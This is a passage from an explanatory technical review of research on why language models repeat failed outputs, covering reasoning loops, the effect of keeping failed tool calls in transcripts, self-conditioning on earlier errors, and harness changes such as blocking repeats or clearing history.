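These results suggest that something other than copying first makes a sequence likely, and that copying makes it more likely once the transcript contains two copies. Similarly, whatever made the calendar assistant likely to issue `create_event(date='March 5')` on the first attempt is still present on the second, and any copying raises the probability further. The repeated command alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

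The experiment is limited evidence about chatbots because the Pythia models had at most 6.9 billion weights, were not trained as assistants, and ran mostly under greedy decoding. The method for reading each head's contribution is also an approximation that the researchers had to train separately.

### When more copies lower the probability

In most of these experiments, the model predicted the next token immediately after the repeated text. When a model retries after an error, however, the user's complaint and usually an apology come between the first attempt and the second. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, August 2026) tested whether the position of the prediction matters.

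Wang gave models 1 to 30 copies of a noun and measured the noun's probability at one of two points. In one version, the model predicted the token directly after the last copy. In the other, an unfinished sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is" followed the copies, and the model predicted its ending.

Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies, as earlier work suggests. In the fresh sentence, it usually rose to an early peak and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, the average probability reached 0.223 after 3 copies but was 0.065 after 30.

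Wang's main statistic makes the pattern look more uniform than it is. For each noun, Wang found the highest probability at any number of copies and calculated how far the probability had fallen from there by 30 copies. The average fall ranged from 14% to 73% across 13 models, which Wang treats as evidence that all 13 show the effect. But the highest probability can occur at 30 copies, so the fall is never negative, and random variation alone would produce a positive average. The average curves are better evidence, and they turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. In Spanish, Chinese, German and French, they turned down in 30 of 42 combinations of model, language and sentence.

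The decline reversed only part of the large initial gain, and thirty copies still made the noun far more likely than none. In four of the models, when Wang removed the copies or replaced them with random words or thirty copies of "table", the noun's probability fell below 0.001, from between 0.042 and 0.260 with all thirty copies present.

Wang also measured attention, and the results suggest that it is not a direct measure of copying. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention on the whole block of copies grew from about 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with thirty, but the noun became less likely over the same range.

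We can't assume from these results that every further failed attempt makes a chatbot more likely to repeat the error in its next reply. The first few attempts could still have that effect, since the average probability peaked at three copies or more in 11 of the 13 models, and many users will give up or change their approach by then.

The results also fit the start of a reply, where the model is writing a fresh sentence much as in Wang's test, better than they fit a repeated function call. Once the model has written `create_event(date='` again, the next token follows the same characters as before, so an induction head can match the earlier text. Wang's fresh sentences contained no such repeated lead-in. The setup also differed from a conversation in that the copies were single words in one unbroken block, the models received them without chat formatting, and the models never wrote freely.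 The test directly after the copies covered only three models.

### Loops inside a model's reasoning

A reasoning model can get stuck in a loop before it gives an answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. The table gives the share of looping responses under greedy decoding for two groups of models.

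| Model | Weights | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. QwQ-32B was the "teacher" in distillation, a method in which developers train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger one. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that much of the looping comes from errors in what the student learned.

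Most of the models looped more on harder problems. The exceptions were two versions of Phi-4, which looped in 43% and 45% of responses. They often found an answer and then kept repeating that they were about to write it out.

Looping became less common at higher temperatures. Temperature is a setting, here called $T$, that controls how random sampling is. The software divides every token's score by it before converting the scores into probabilities:

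$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at $T=1$, the first has a probability of about 0.69 at $T=0.5$ and 0.55 at $T=2$. A higher temperature therefore gives the model more chances to leave a loop, but it doesn't teach the model the right next step. At high temperatures, the student models still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

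### Two proposed causes

To find out how learning errors could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on recorded walks through many artificial mazes. In each maze, a path leads from a start point to a junction with five routes, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, the recorded walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would never jump back under greedy decoding, since moving forward is always more likely.

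Choosing a route at the junction is hard to learn, because the model has to work out which of the five leads to the goal. A model that can't tell them apart does best in training by hedging. It divides the 0.7 equally among the five routes and gives each of them 0.14, while jumping back keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding then jumps back, returns to the junction, and jumps back again. More generally, if the recorded walks jump back with probability $p$ and the model can't distinguish $n$ routes, jumping back wins whenever:

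$$p>\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$, three routes are already enough. The trained models did go back and forth between the start and the junction in this way. In one version of the task, they gave jumping back an average probability of about 0.35, higher than in the recorded walks.

Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but the explanation only involves how a model divides its probability among possible outputs. In written reasoning, the easy option might be restating the problem, and the hard one finding the next step of a proof. Likewise, when a chatbot has to fix an obscure bug, the old code could remain the single most likely output because the probability of a repair is spread over many candidates. The calendar case should be easier, since the user has supplied the right format.

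The second proposed cause doesn't require a hard choice. In another version of the maze, the recorded walks chose among the five routes at random, so the correct probability of each was 0.2. The trained model's estimates were off by around 0.05 and tended to be off in the same direction. Its most likely route stayed the same on 96.7% of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding, a small but lasting lead is enough to send the model down the same wrong route repeatedly.

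This happened even in a variant where the training walks were less likely to choose a route they had already tried, by 0.1 for each such route. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would never take the same wrong route twice under greedy decoding, but the trained model still gave the same route the highest probability on 61.6% of consecutive visits.

How well a higher temperature worked depended on the cause. In the version of the maze with the hard choice, a model at $T=1$ took an average of 105.5 steps, while a perfect learner would take 24.8. In the version with five equally likely routes, the model averaged 44.7 steps, compared with 27.7 for a perfect learner. In the plain-language summary of *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, the researchers write that a proper fix probably requires changes to training.

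Both proposed causes concern how a loop begins. Self-reinforcement can then make the loop harder to leave. In two real reasoning traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop started. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the maze by replacing about one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth forever. Models trained on this data began much like the earlier ones, but the longer they looped, the closer the probability of looping again got to 1. This supports the view that a small amount of repetitive training text can produce strong self-reinforcement.

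Of the real traces, one from OpenThinker3-1.5B most closely resembles the apologize-then-repeat loop. The model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, which implied that this digit had to be 0, and it wrote that this was a contradiction. It then started again and made the same mistake five more times, reaching the same contradiction each time. Nobody had corrected the model, so this falls outside the definition of the loop, but it shows that a model can write that something is wrong and still repeat the step that caused it.

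Pipis and colleagues then had the teacher, QwQ-32B, take over this trace at two points. When it started from the first contradiction, the teacher found and repaired the mistake in all five greedy continuations. At a temperature of 0.7, it did so in all 50 continuations, compared with 19 out of 50 for the student. The second point came later, when the student had got through that loop but was stuck in another, listing the same sums repeatedly. All of the teacher's greedy continuations from there also got stuck. At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher made progress in 34 out of 50 continuations, compared with 10 out of 50 for the student.

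The researchers suggest that the confused text before the second point may have led the teacher to continue the loop. The evidence comes from one trace, and GPT-5 judged the sampled continuations. The two points also involve different steps of the problem, so the second may have been harder to continue from. If the researchers are right, a model that could have fixed an error early may fail to fix it once its transcript contains enough failed attempts, even when a weaker model wrote them.

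## What a failed attempt does when it stays in the transcript

When a model retries after a correction, its tendency to copy earlier text should make it more likely to repeat the failed attempt, while the correction should make it less likely to. Gumaan (2026) compared these two effects in *Feedback That Backfires*.

In Gumaan's study, the corrections are error messages from a program. Keeping a failed tool call and its error message in the transcript made the six small models tested more likely, on average, to repeat the call. Developers normally have an agent's harness keep both because they assume that a model that has seen the error will avoid the call that caused it. Later experiments, including some by Gumaan, suggest that keeping them doesn't increase repetition of errors the model was already likely to make, and perhaps doesn't increase repetition in larger models.

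### Corrective gain and its two terms

Take a transcript $C$ that ends just before the model acts, a call $a$ that will fail at that point, and the error message $e$ that the program returns. Gumaan computed the log-probability of the call twice, first with $C$ alone and then with the failed call and its error message added. The corrective gain $G$ is the fall from the first value to the second:

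$$G=\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C,\,a,\,e)$$

In the calendar example, $G$ compares the probability of `create_event(date='March 5')` right after the user's request with its probability once the transcript also contains that call and the complaint about it. If the record works as developers intend, the failed call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. A negative $G$ means the call became more likely, which Gumaan calls feedback inversion.

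The gain only gives the net result. To separate copying from the effect of the message, Gumaan added a third transcript, in which the program answers the failed call with the neutral reply $n$, "Call recorded." This reply doesn't indicate whether the call worked. The copying term is the change that comes from having the call in the transcript with a neutral reply, and the meaning term is the further change when the error message takes the place of that reply:

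$$\text{copying}=\log p(a\mid C,\,a,\,n)-\log p(a\mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning}=\log p(a\mid C,\,a,\,e)-\log p(a\mid C,\,a,\,n)$$

The two terms sum to $-G$ because the log-probability after the neutral reply cancels out. A model that made good use of the error message would have a strongly negative meaning term, and $G$ would be positive if that term outweighed the copying.

The unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. In this part of the study, Gumaan fed the models each call token by token and read off the probabilities. The models generated nothing, so random sampling didn't affect the results.

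### One model in numbers

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion weights, the log-probability of the failed call rose by an average of 9.91 nats after the attempt when the reply was neutral. The real error message raised it by another 4.00 nats. Copying made up 71% of the total increase of 13.91 nats, which counts as a gain of −13.91 nats because the failed call became more likely.

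The meaning of the error message should have made a repeat less likely, but the message made one even more likely. Gumaan tentatively suggests that this happens because an error message has to name the tool and the faulty argument again, which gives the model more text to copy.

An increase of 13.91 nats multiplies a probability by about 1.1 million. A repeat is still unlikely, because most of these calls were very improbable to begin with. If a call started at one in a billion (a made-up figure), it would end up at about one in a thousand. Because the calls were around 15 tokens long, each token became only about 2.6 times as probable on average.

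Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four candidates rose from 0.013 before the failure to 0.602 after it, which made it more likely than the other three together. But this share excludes everything else the model could write. Greedy decoding reproduced the failed call exactly in only 3% of cases, up from 0% before the failure, though a single different token is enough to break an exact match.

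### Six models and two kinds of task

The tool calls came from a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages, a calendar and unit conversion. Gumaan took correct calls and broke them in eight fixed ways, such as dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name. One of these, almost the same as the error in the calendar example, turns `list_events(date='2026-09-19')` into `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`, although the instructions at the start of the transcript specify the date format. For badly formatted arguments, such as this date or a name in place of an email address, the average gain was between −13.2 and −23.9 nats, depending on the model.

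Gumaan introduced errors into the calls using a fixed procedure, so the test calls for every model could come from the same pool. The drawback is that the models didn't make these errors themselves.

| Model | Copying (nats) | Meaning (nats) | Gain (nats) | Failed call's share among four candidates | Exact greedy repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | +21.69 | +2.23 | −23.92 | 0.142 → 0.875 | 43% |
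| SmolLM2-360M | +16.08 | +2.54 | −18.62 | 0.117 → 0.753 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +9.91 | +4.00 | −13.91 | 0.013 → 0.602 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +18.25 | +2.78 | −21.50 | 0.006 → 0.296 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +9.42 | +3.26 | −12.41 | 0.009 → 0.246 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +11.67 | +2.24 | −13.91 | 0.050 → 0.476 | 27% |

The number in each name is roughly the number of weights, in millions (M) or billions (B). (For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two terms don't quite add up to the gain, perhaps because the averages cover slightly different sets of calls.)

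The gain was negative for all six models, and for 90% to 100% of calls, so a few extreme cases can't explain the average. Copying accounted for 83% of the total effect. But the gain poorly predicted whether a model would repeat itself. Qwen3-0.6B had the second most negative gain and never repeated a call exactly under greedy decoding, while SmolLM2-1.7B had a much less negative gain and did so in 27% of cases.

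The second task was program repair. Gumaan took short Python functions that passed their tests, made one small edit to each that caused it to fail, and used Python's own error output as the correction. This guards against the result coming from the wording of the office simulator's error messages. In the three smallest models of the SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 families, the average gain was −73.55 nats. A function has about five times as many tokens as a tool call, so the raw numbers aren't comparable, but the gain per token was about −1 nat in both tasks.

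In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative, as it should be. For SmolLM2-360M, it was −0.67 nats, while the copying term was +71.02. Gumaan concludes that these models can read error messages to some extent, but that copying outweighs the effect of what they read, so the fault lies with the harness and not with the models' understanding.

The copying term is large, but the meaning term is also far weaker than it would be in a model that responded properly to error messages, so the measurements don't establish which is at fault. In another comparison, Gumaan replaced the failure message with one reporting that the same call had succeeded. In five of the six models, a repeat was on average no less likely after the failure message than after the success message, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B it was 2.90 nats more likely. A success message also gives the model a reason not to repeat the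 call, since it should move on to the next step. A model that made better use of error messages might overcome the copying without any change to the harness.

The correct call usually became more likely too, by 4.30 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But the failed call gained 13.12 nats more than the correct one did.

### Changing what the transcript records

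If copying is the main cause, the wording of the error message should matter little, and the number of times the failed call appears should matter more. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B by varying the record and comparing each version with the standard one, call by call.

Rewording the error message had almost no effect. Shortening it to a bare error category changed the log-probability of a repeat by −0.28 nats. Adding a description of the tool and a hint about the correct argument changed the log-probability by −0.20. Telling the model at the start of the transcript not to repeat failed calls changed it by +0.07. All three changes are within the range of chance.

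Extra copies of a failed call in the transcript made a repeat more likely. The call's log-probability was 3.33 nats higher after two failures than after one, and 4.03 nats higher after three. Most of the increase came with the second failure, much as the probability of a repeated sentence levels off in experiments without corrections. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised its log-probability by 0.71 nats on average, with almost all of the increase in SmolLM2-135M. Moving the failure further back in the transcript lowered the log-probability by 0.88 nats, so the effect didn't depend much on the failure being recent.

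Three controls address other explanations. To test whether any recorded failure raises the probability of similar calls, Gumaan recorded the failure of a different wrong call instead and scored the original call as before. The original call was 13.71 nats less likely than when the transcript contained it. The two calls were broken versions of the same correct call and shared most of their text, so some copying remained in this control, and the part of the effect that depends on the exact text is probably larger than 13.71 nats.

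In the next control, the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of the failure, for example that the call to `find_contact` failed because the tool did not recognize an argument name. This lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 16.37 nats in the two models and removed 76% of the effect across all six. A note reading only "[attempt 1 failed]" lowered the log-probability slightly more, by 18.62 nats. Since that note contained no diagnosis, the benefit must have come mainly from removing the call.

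Error messages are longer than the neutral reply "Call recorded.", so as a last control Gumaan padded that reply to the same length. The copying term rose from 14.50 to 16.64 nats and the meaning term fell from 2.84 to 2.43, so length doesn't explain the large copying term.

### Letting the agent act

These measurements describe what a model would probably write after a call that someone else chose. To see what happens when a model makes its own mistakes, Gumaan had Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six actions per task. The table compares six ways of handling a failed call. An exact repeat is a failed action identical to an earlier failed action on the same task, and the first column of figures gives exact repeats as a share of all failed actions. A loop is a run that used all six actions and repeated at least one of them.

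| Treatment of failed calls | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with the error message (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Standard, plus a "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced by a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Standard, with the failed text blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Replaced by a description and blocked | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleted, along with the error message | 80% | 67% | 33% |

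Deleting the failure gave by far the worst repetition, with a repeat rate of 80%. Deletion restarts the failed step from the same context, so greedy decoding produced the same call again until the model ran out of actions. The maximum rate is 83%, because a run of six identical failed calls has five repeats in six actions. Gumaan didn't test deletion with sampling.

Blocking had the clearest benefit. When the model had written all but the last token of an earlier failed call, the software set that token's probability to zero. The model could still begin the call the same way and finish it differently. Exact repeats fell by 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 38.

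A model can still make the same error when its old text is blocked. In one task, it had to save a converted distance to a file and wrote the content as `str(54.6806)`, which the simulator rejected. In the standard transcript, it sent the same call five times. With the old text blocked, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan's measure doesn't count these calls as repeats, even in a stricter version that ignores argument order, so the 8% figure leaves such cases out. But the error was the same, because a user could have sent the identical correction each time.

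The description reduced repeats to 16%, but with so few tasks the difference from the standard transcript could be chance. In the file-saving task, the model still sent the faulty call five times. The transcript contained no failed call to copy at that point, so the model must have arrived at the same call from the task itself.

The evidence on the "do not repeat" instruction is inconclusive. On fixed calls, the instruction had no visible effect. In the free runs, Gumaan puts the change in exact repeats at −17 points on matched tasks, with an interval from −44 to +12, so a large reduction is still possible. Runs with the instruction also had the best success rate, solving 14 of 24 tasks instead of 10. Gumaan does not claim to know why, but suggests that the instruction might make the model more careful in general.

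Reducing repetition did not increase success. Blocking repeats left the number of solved tasks at 10, and the model solved two fewer with the description. (One passage in the paper says that the description raised success and the instruction increased repetition, but the results table shows the opposite in both cases.) Repetition was also not the only problem. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose where the simulator expected a call, such as writing that it had cancelled a meeting instead of cancelling it. Preventing a repeat saves an action, but a model this small often can't do anything useful with it.

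### Errors the model was already likely to make

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, October 2026) applied the same measure to Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The eight models were again small, with at most 1.7 billion weights each. The results change what the first study means for the apologize-then-repeat loop.

Gumaan first used failing moves constructed in advance, as in the office tasks. The average gain was again negative, at −1.38 nats per token, and copying caused nearly all of it. The pattern was less uniform than before. Only four of the eight models had a clearly negative gain, and Llama-3.2-1B had a clearly positive one. The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game.

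The effect reversed when Gumaan used errors that the models were inclined to make. For each position, Gumaan took the failing move that the model ranked highest, provided it was among the model's top three. These moves became less likely after the failure, by an average of 1.34 nats per token. Greedy decoding would have chosen them in 66% of cases before the failure and in 32% afterwards.

To explain the difference, Gumaan compared each failing move's log-probability before and after the record of the failure. A move that started one nat per token higher than another ended only 0.18 nats higher. Writing a move into the transcript thus seems to pull its probability towards a middling level, raising it for a move that the model would never have produced and lowering it for one that the model was about to produce.

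Both effects appear under greedy decoding. Among moves that started with a probability below 1%, greedy decoding chose none before the failure and 22% after it. Among moves that started above 30%, the share chosen fell from 91% to 38%. When a description replaced the move, greedy decoding chose 0% of the unlikely moves, which is better than with the full record, but 60% of the likely ones, which is worse.

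Gumaan points out that almost any change to a transcript would weaken the link between a move's earlier and later probability. A description also changes the transcript, but with it a move that started one nat higher still ended 0.75 nats higher. Most of the levelling therefore comes from having the move itself in the transcript.

In an apologize-then-repeat loop, the model wrote the first attempt itself, so that attempt was probably a likely output. If the results from the games carry over to tool calls, which Gumaan did not test, keeping `create_event(date='March 5')` in the transcript makes a second "March 5" less likely than the first was, though it may still be the model's top choice. The gain of −13.91 nats for Qwen2.5-0.5B would then mostly reflect a different risk, that a model picks up errors it would not have made itself, for example from code a user pasted in.

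This reading also fits the free runs in the office tasks, where the model made its own errors. It repeated them far less often when the failed call stayed in the transcript than when the harness deleted it. The conditions ranked similarly in free play in the games, where on average 72% of failed moves were exact repeats with the standard transcript, 71% with the instruction, 75% with a description, 94% after deletion and 3% with blocking. But the two models that played were so weak that the referee rejected 81% of their moves. Blocking hardly changed that figure, because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another.

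The games study also examined when in training the effect arises, using OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The one-billion-weight model already had a negative gain, −0.52 nats per token, when it had only been trained to predict text. This fits the idea that copying mechanisms such as induction heads cause the effect. Further training on example replies changed the gain little. Preference training improved it the most, to −0.12, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

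After preference training, the models were no longer more likely to make a move when the transcript already contained it with a neutral reply. This training may therefore reduce copying even if it also encourages apologies. But the evidence in Gumaan comes from one series of models and doesn't show whether the training method or the content of the preferences made the difference.

### Larger models

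The first study's six models are tiny by current standards, and the effect was weaker in larger members of the same family. In the three SmolLM2 models, the gain went from −23.92 to −18.62 to −13.91 nats as size increased. Gumaan fitted a line to the gains of all six models, and it reached zero at 37.6 billion weights. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan reports the 37.6 billion figure to argue against relying on it.

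In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) report the only known measurements of corrective gain on larger models. They studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion weights in simulated tasks with failing tools. In an additional exploratory analysis, they computed the gain for most of these models, leaving out the Gemma 4 models because they did not fit the scoring method. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token for the smaller models and +0.52 for the larger ones, which means that the record of a failure made each token of the failed call roughly 35% to 40% less probable. In about 12% of cases, however, the record made the failed call more likely.

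The two studies used different calls as well as different models, so their results don't establish that larger models have overcome the problem. Woo and colleagues used three kinds of failure: temporary ones such as a dropped connection, refusals of access, and errors that the agent could fix by changing a value. In the first two kinds, nothing was wrong with the call itself, so a good model would have been quite likely to write it. According to the reasoning in the games study, a likely call should have a positive gain even in a small model. Running Gumaan's broken calls on larger models would show how much of the change comes from size, and Gumaan estimates that this takes only a few hundred computations per model.

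Some models may also give up on calls that would have worked if repeated. In the first experiment, the right response to a temporary failure was to repeat the call. With the standard transcript, five of the six models did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, never did. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call in 98% of cases, but when access had been refused and it should have stopped, it did so in only 2%. The tendency to repeat failed calls can therefore differ greatly between models of about the same size.

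*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's commercial model Gemini-3-Flash also often repeated a call with identical arguments after a failure message or an empty result. On two question-answering benchmarks, it repeated a call at least once in 30% to 45% of tasks when it decided on one step at a time, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the whole sequence of calls in advance. The other models in the study showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. These rates count every repeated call, including any that did not follow a failure. To tell whether the record of a failure made a repeat more likely or merely failed to prevent it, we would also need the probability the model gave the call before first making it.

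All of these corrections come from programs, and a user's complaint could affect the model differently. People explain errors in their own words, sometimes quote the wrong output, and often receive an apology, which also stays in the transcript. None of these studies measured how an apology changes the probability that the model repeats the error.

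## How earlier mistakes in a conversation lead to later ones

An error in the transcript can also make different errors more likely. Suppose the calendar assistant sends "March 5" in the wrong format, then adds three more appointments and puts one in the wrong time zone. If the formatting error made the time zone error more likely, this is self-conditioning, in which a model makes errors more often when its transcript contains earlier errors in its own replies. It can happen even if nobody corrected the first error.

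A single conversation can't reveal self-conditioning, because the assistant might have chosen the wrong time zone even without the earlier errors. Researchers have to compare many transcripts that are alike except for the errors in them. Most of the experiments below involve no corrections, so they show how earlier errors affect later answers when nothing in the transcript marks them as errors.

### A running total with planted errors

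*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured self-conditioning with a task in which every step is easy. The model first receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The user then sends one word per turn, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total, and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

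An error in one turn does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the new word's value to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model answers 59 after "coach", and the next word, "doubt", is worth −64, then −5 counts as correct even if 59 was wrong.

Long tasks are hard even if earlier errors don't make later ones more likely. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability $p$, its chance of completing $t$ turns without an error is $p^t$. With $p=0.99$, this falls to about one half after 69 turns. Self-conditioning is the further claim that $p$ itself falls once the transcript contains errors.

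Sinha and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and had them answer without intermediate thinking. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the conversation went on.

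A model's accuracy could decline over a conversation because of its earlier errors or simply because the transcript grows longer. To separate the two causes, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier replies were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which length can't explain because the transcripts were about equally long in every condition.

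Copying an old total doesn't easily explain it either, since a transcript of correct totals contains just as many to copy. Sinha and colleagues suggest a more general kind of imitation. A series of wrong totals may be most likely to continue with another wrong total, so the model's wrong replies act like worked examples in a prompt.

### Larger models and more realistic tasks

Larger models can stay accurate through a long conversation, but earlier errors still make them more likely to err. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3, which each have more than 200 billion weights and were run without thinking. After a history of correct replies, the models were nearly perfect at turn 100. After a history with planted errors, their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

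It is less clear whether self-conditioning is stronger in larger models. The main text of the paper claims only that size doesn't reduce it, while a caption says that size increases it. Larger models are more accurate with an error-free history, so a bigger drop may partly reflect their higher starting point. The researchers also ran only 20 to 50 conversations for each of the largest models, compared with 100 for the smaller ones.

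Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three existing tests to see whether something similar happens outside arithmetic. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (simulated household chores), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because the researchers searched for notes about agents repeating earlier mistakes, a method that would also pick up agents simply stuck in a loop, and because nobody reran the tasks without the first mistake.

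### How often the same error comes back

In the running-sum task, the right answer changes almost every turn, so copying an earlier wrong answer is of little use. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied the opposite case, where the user keeps asking the same question. They inserted a wrong answer into the transcript as if the model had given it, then had the user ask again without indicating that the answer was wrong. In some conditions, this exchange appeared several times.

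The table covers seven open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. It shows how much of each model's wrong answers the planted answer made up after two, five and ten planted replies. The researchers picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong options, so its share should be roughly a third if it had no influence.

| Model | Weights | Two | Five | Ten |
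|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 87% | 90% | 94% |

In every model, the planted answer made up a larger share of the errors as the number of copies grew. Model size had no consistent effect. After ten copies, the larger Qwen2.5 model repeated the planted answer more than the smaller one, while the larger Llama model repeated it less.

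Across six sets of questions, the accuracy of three small models also fell, by 10% to 42% after one planted reply and by 24% to 62% after five.

Nam and colleagues also tested three proprietary models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, planted replies lowered accuracy by an average of 37%. On programming problems, five planted replies lowered it by 36%. For these tasks, they planted each model's own most common wrong answer where it had one, so the errors were more realistic than randomly chosen options.

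A wrong answer suggested by the user lowered accuracy slightly more, by 39% on the shape problems and 45% in programming. This is mildly encouraging for someone trying to correct a model, because the models in these tests did not favour their own earlier text over the user's words. However, a suggested answer gives the model something to copy, and many users who complain say only that something is wrong.

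Correct answers had a similar effect. For five programming problems, the researchers planted a valid solution that used an unusual approach. In 50 attempts at each of three of these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had produced 13, 3 and 27 different programs. After five planted replies, it wrote the same program all 50 times for each problem. The models therefore stayed close to whatever the transcript contained, whether it was right or wrong, and this did harm when it was wrong.

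### Imitating earlier replies

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies, which the paper calls conversational inertia. The researchers studied agents that play games and carry out simulated tasks over many rounds, and looked for signs of this imitation in the models' attention.

When an agent wrote, say, the tenth token of a new reply, it gave an unusually large share of its attention to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. These high attention values form diagonal lines on a grid that plots new tokens against old ones, so the researchers call the pattern diagonal attention.

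In one study, an agent's attention to its own earlier replies grew as the history got longer, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The researchers averaged the attention weights from the model's last layer over all the attention heads. For each token of the new reply, they added up the weights that fell within five tokens of the matching position in earlier replies, and then averaged these sums.

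An induction head finds earlier text by matching what came before it, whereas diagonal attention finds it by position. If the calendar assistant starts both attempts with the same words, both mechanisms would lead to "March", and an average over all heads can't distinguish them.

The attention pattern doesn't prove what causes the imitation, and Wan and colleagues explicitly don't claim it does. A model might attend to its earlier replies only to keep the same format. In Wang's experiments with repeated nouns, more attention to the copies did not always mean more copying.

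Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that the content of the history matters. They started an agent from the same position in a maze with one of two made-up four-move histories, either an efficient route (left, left, up, up) or a back-and-forth one (right, left, right, left). The agent then had up to 60 steps to reach the goal, in 64 runs for each history. It did much worse after the back-and-forth history, although the best route to the goal was the same.

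The effect outlasted the planted moves. In one condition, the harness kept only the six most recent rounds, so the four bad moves soon dropped out of the transcript. The agent still scored only 3.1, presumably because it had copied the bad moves and the copies filled those six rounds. When the harness instead cleared nearly the whole history periodically, the agent scored 32.8.

### Removing part of the history

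If earlier errors cause later ones, deleting them from the conversation should reduce later errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns of the running-sum task. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. Deleting turns works unusually well for this task because it requires only the model's last total, the new word and the list of numbers. Deletion also shortens the transcript, which may account for part of the improvement.

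Wan and colleagues compared several ways of handling the conversation history in eight tasks, including the maze, WebShop and the number puzzle 2048. With periodic clearing, the harness deleted all but the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. A round is one message from the simulated environment and the model's reply. The table gives average scores across the eight tasks. Qwen3-8B ran with thinking turned off.

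| Model | Full history | Six most recent rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

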